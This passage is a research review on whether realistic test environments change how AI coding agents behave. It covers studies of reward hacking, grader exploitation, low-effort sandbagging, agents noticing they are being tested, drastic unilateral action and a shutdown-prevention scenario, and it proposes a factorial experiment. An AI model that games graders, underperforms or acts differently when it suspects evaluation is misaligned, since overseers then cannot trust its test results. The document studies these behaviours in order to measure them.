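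Auriel also argues that an agent may recognise a simulation by how it looks, for example if it sees nonsense email addresses in a business program or the same small server setup in every task. Auriel reports that such agents look up answers, exploit the grader or put in little effort, and that training then reinforces this behavior. These claims come from a practitioner's experience, without measurements. One of the examples also suggests that realistic material can lead to shortcuts, since an agent that looks up an answer because it recognises an open-source project is reacting to real source material.

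An agent can become aware that it is being tested because the request is odd or because its surroundings are artificial, and a controlled test has to distinguish the two. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates them in its tests of whether agents would sabotage research. A request with very high stakes may look like a test even when the files are realistic, because agents rarely get such requests in ordinary use.

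Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested how an agent's surroundings affect reward hacking. They used Petri, in which one language model invents a scenario and simulates the tools while another acts as the agent. In five scenarios, the agent was told to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no honest solution could pass. The researchers ran these scenarios with and without giving the simulator real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to copy from.

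Realism was measured by having a judging model pick the real log from a pair containing one real and one simulated log. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated log, so it would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Real materials raised it from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking by the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't change significantly. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking rose slightly, though the uncertainty was large.

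This is evidence against a large effect of appearance, at least for these models. But there were only 50 simulated logs per condition, so chance could hide a difference of 10 to 20 points. The judge also still recognized two thirds of the improved simulations. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only if it were almost certain it was in real use.

They also found that real materials help little when the situation itself is implausible. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

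In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), making simulated events more realistic raised scores for concerning behavior in three models and lowered them in a fourth, GPT-5.5. These scores are a broad measure that isn't limited to reward hacking. To increase realism, the researchers had a copy of the tested model criticize each event and choose the most realistic version. This raised the realism win rate for all four models, for example from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

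But the method had changed the requests as well as their appearance. The scenarios became longer, more gradual and less blunt. They no longer contained the situations in which GPT-5.5 had taken drastic action on its own, and their subtler requests were more likely to lead Sonnet 4.6 to do harmful work. The simulations also followed their original instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5. So the mixed result can't show how a model would respond to the same request in a more convincing setting.

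Ahlqvist and colleagues came closer to that comparison by running models inside the programs developers use to run coding agents. Using 12 coding scenarios and 12 rewordings of them, they found that concerning behavior rose slightly for most models and fell slightly for two. The largest change was in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rose from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. So there is no consistent evidence that realistic surroundings make agents behave better. None of these experiments involved training a model, so Auriel's claim about training remains untested.

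### Separating realism from its confounds

None of these studies changes one part of realism, keeps the authors and the grader the same, and then counts the shortcuts in the tasks. The two best-controlled comparisons measure something else:

| Comparison | What else changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Small and full chains in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Type of work, amount of data, hidden checks | How often agents took shortcuts |
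| Historical and synthetic rules | Authors, lists of known loopholes, the model's prior knowledge | Share of known loopholes found |
| Synthetic and fictional rules | Little besides the story | Share of known loopholes found |
| Raw and standardised research code | Choice of tasks, access to test data, scoring, auditing | Tasks or runs with gaming |
| Simulations with and without real materials | Little besides the surroundings | How often agents took one kind of shortcut |

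The same confounds affect comparisons between existing benchmarks. SWE-bench and RESYN differ in source material, but also in who wrote the tasks, how many files the agent can open and how completely the grader checks the answer. If one had fewer shortcuts, any of these differences could be the reason. In text datasets, MultiNLI has weaker artifacts than SNLI, but the two differ in both their sources and how they were collected. *Terminal Wrench* searched several task sources for shortcuts with the same models, but it doesn't rate how realistic the tasks are.

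A study of a different question shows how to separate such causes. In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, researchers built 11 environments with 12 features that they could switch on and off, such as human oversight or a conflict between the agent's goals and its operators'. They ran 23 models more than 600,000 times with random combinations of these features and recorded how often the agents acted against people's intentions. Because the features varied independently, they could estimate the effect of each one.

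Two of the strongest effects came from an instruction not to do things people would disapprove of and an instruction about whether to act independently or consult people when uncertain. This suggests that ambiguity about what is allowed can change an agent's tendency toward unsanctioned behavior, although the study covered such behavior in general and not spurious solutions specifically.

Researchers could use the same design to study realism by having one team write 320 tasks and randomly vary four things: real or invented source material, a small or large workspace, a short or long task, and a clear or vague instruction. Each of the 16 combinations would have 20 tasks. Agents with the same budget would then search every task for exploits to measure opportunity, and other agents would attempt the tasks normally to measure propensity.

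Each feature would be present in 160 tasks and absent from the other 160. If about a fifth of the tasks were exploitable, the standard error of the difference in that share between the two groups would be 4.5 percentage points, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more tasks.

The source material would be the hardest part to vary, because a real problem has its own history and an invented version may be easier or less coherent. The researchers could partly solve this by disguising half of the real tasks, as Chen and colleagues disguised well-known programs. This would separate the effect of memory from the other effects of real material.

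An experiment that keeps the grader fixed can't measure the effect of the grader's completeness, so that requires a separate one. Researchers could score the same rollouts with a partial grader and a fuller one, both hidden from the agent, and then read the rollouts that only the partial grader accepts to see which spurious solutions it lets through.
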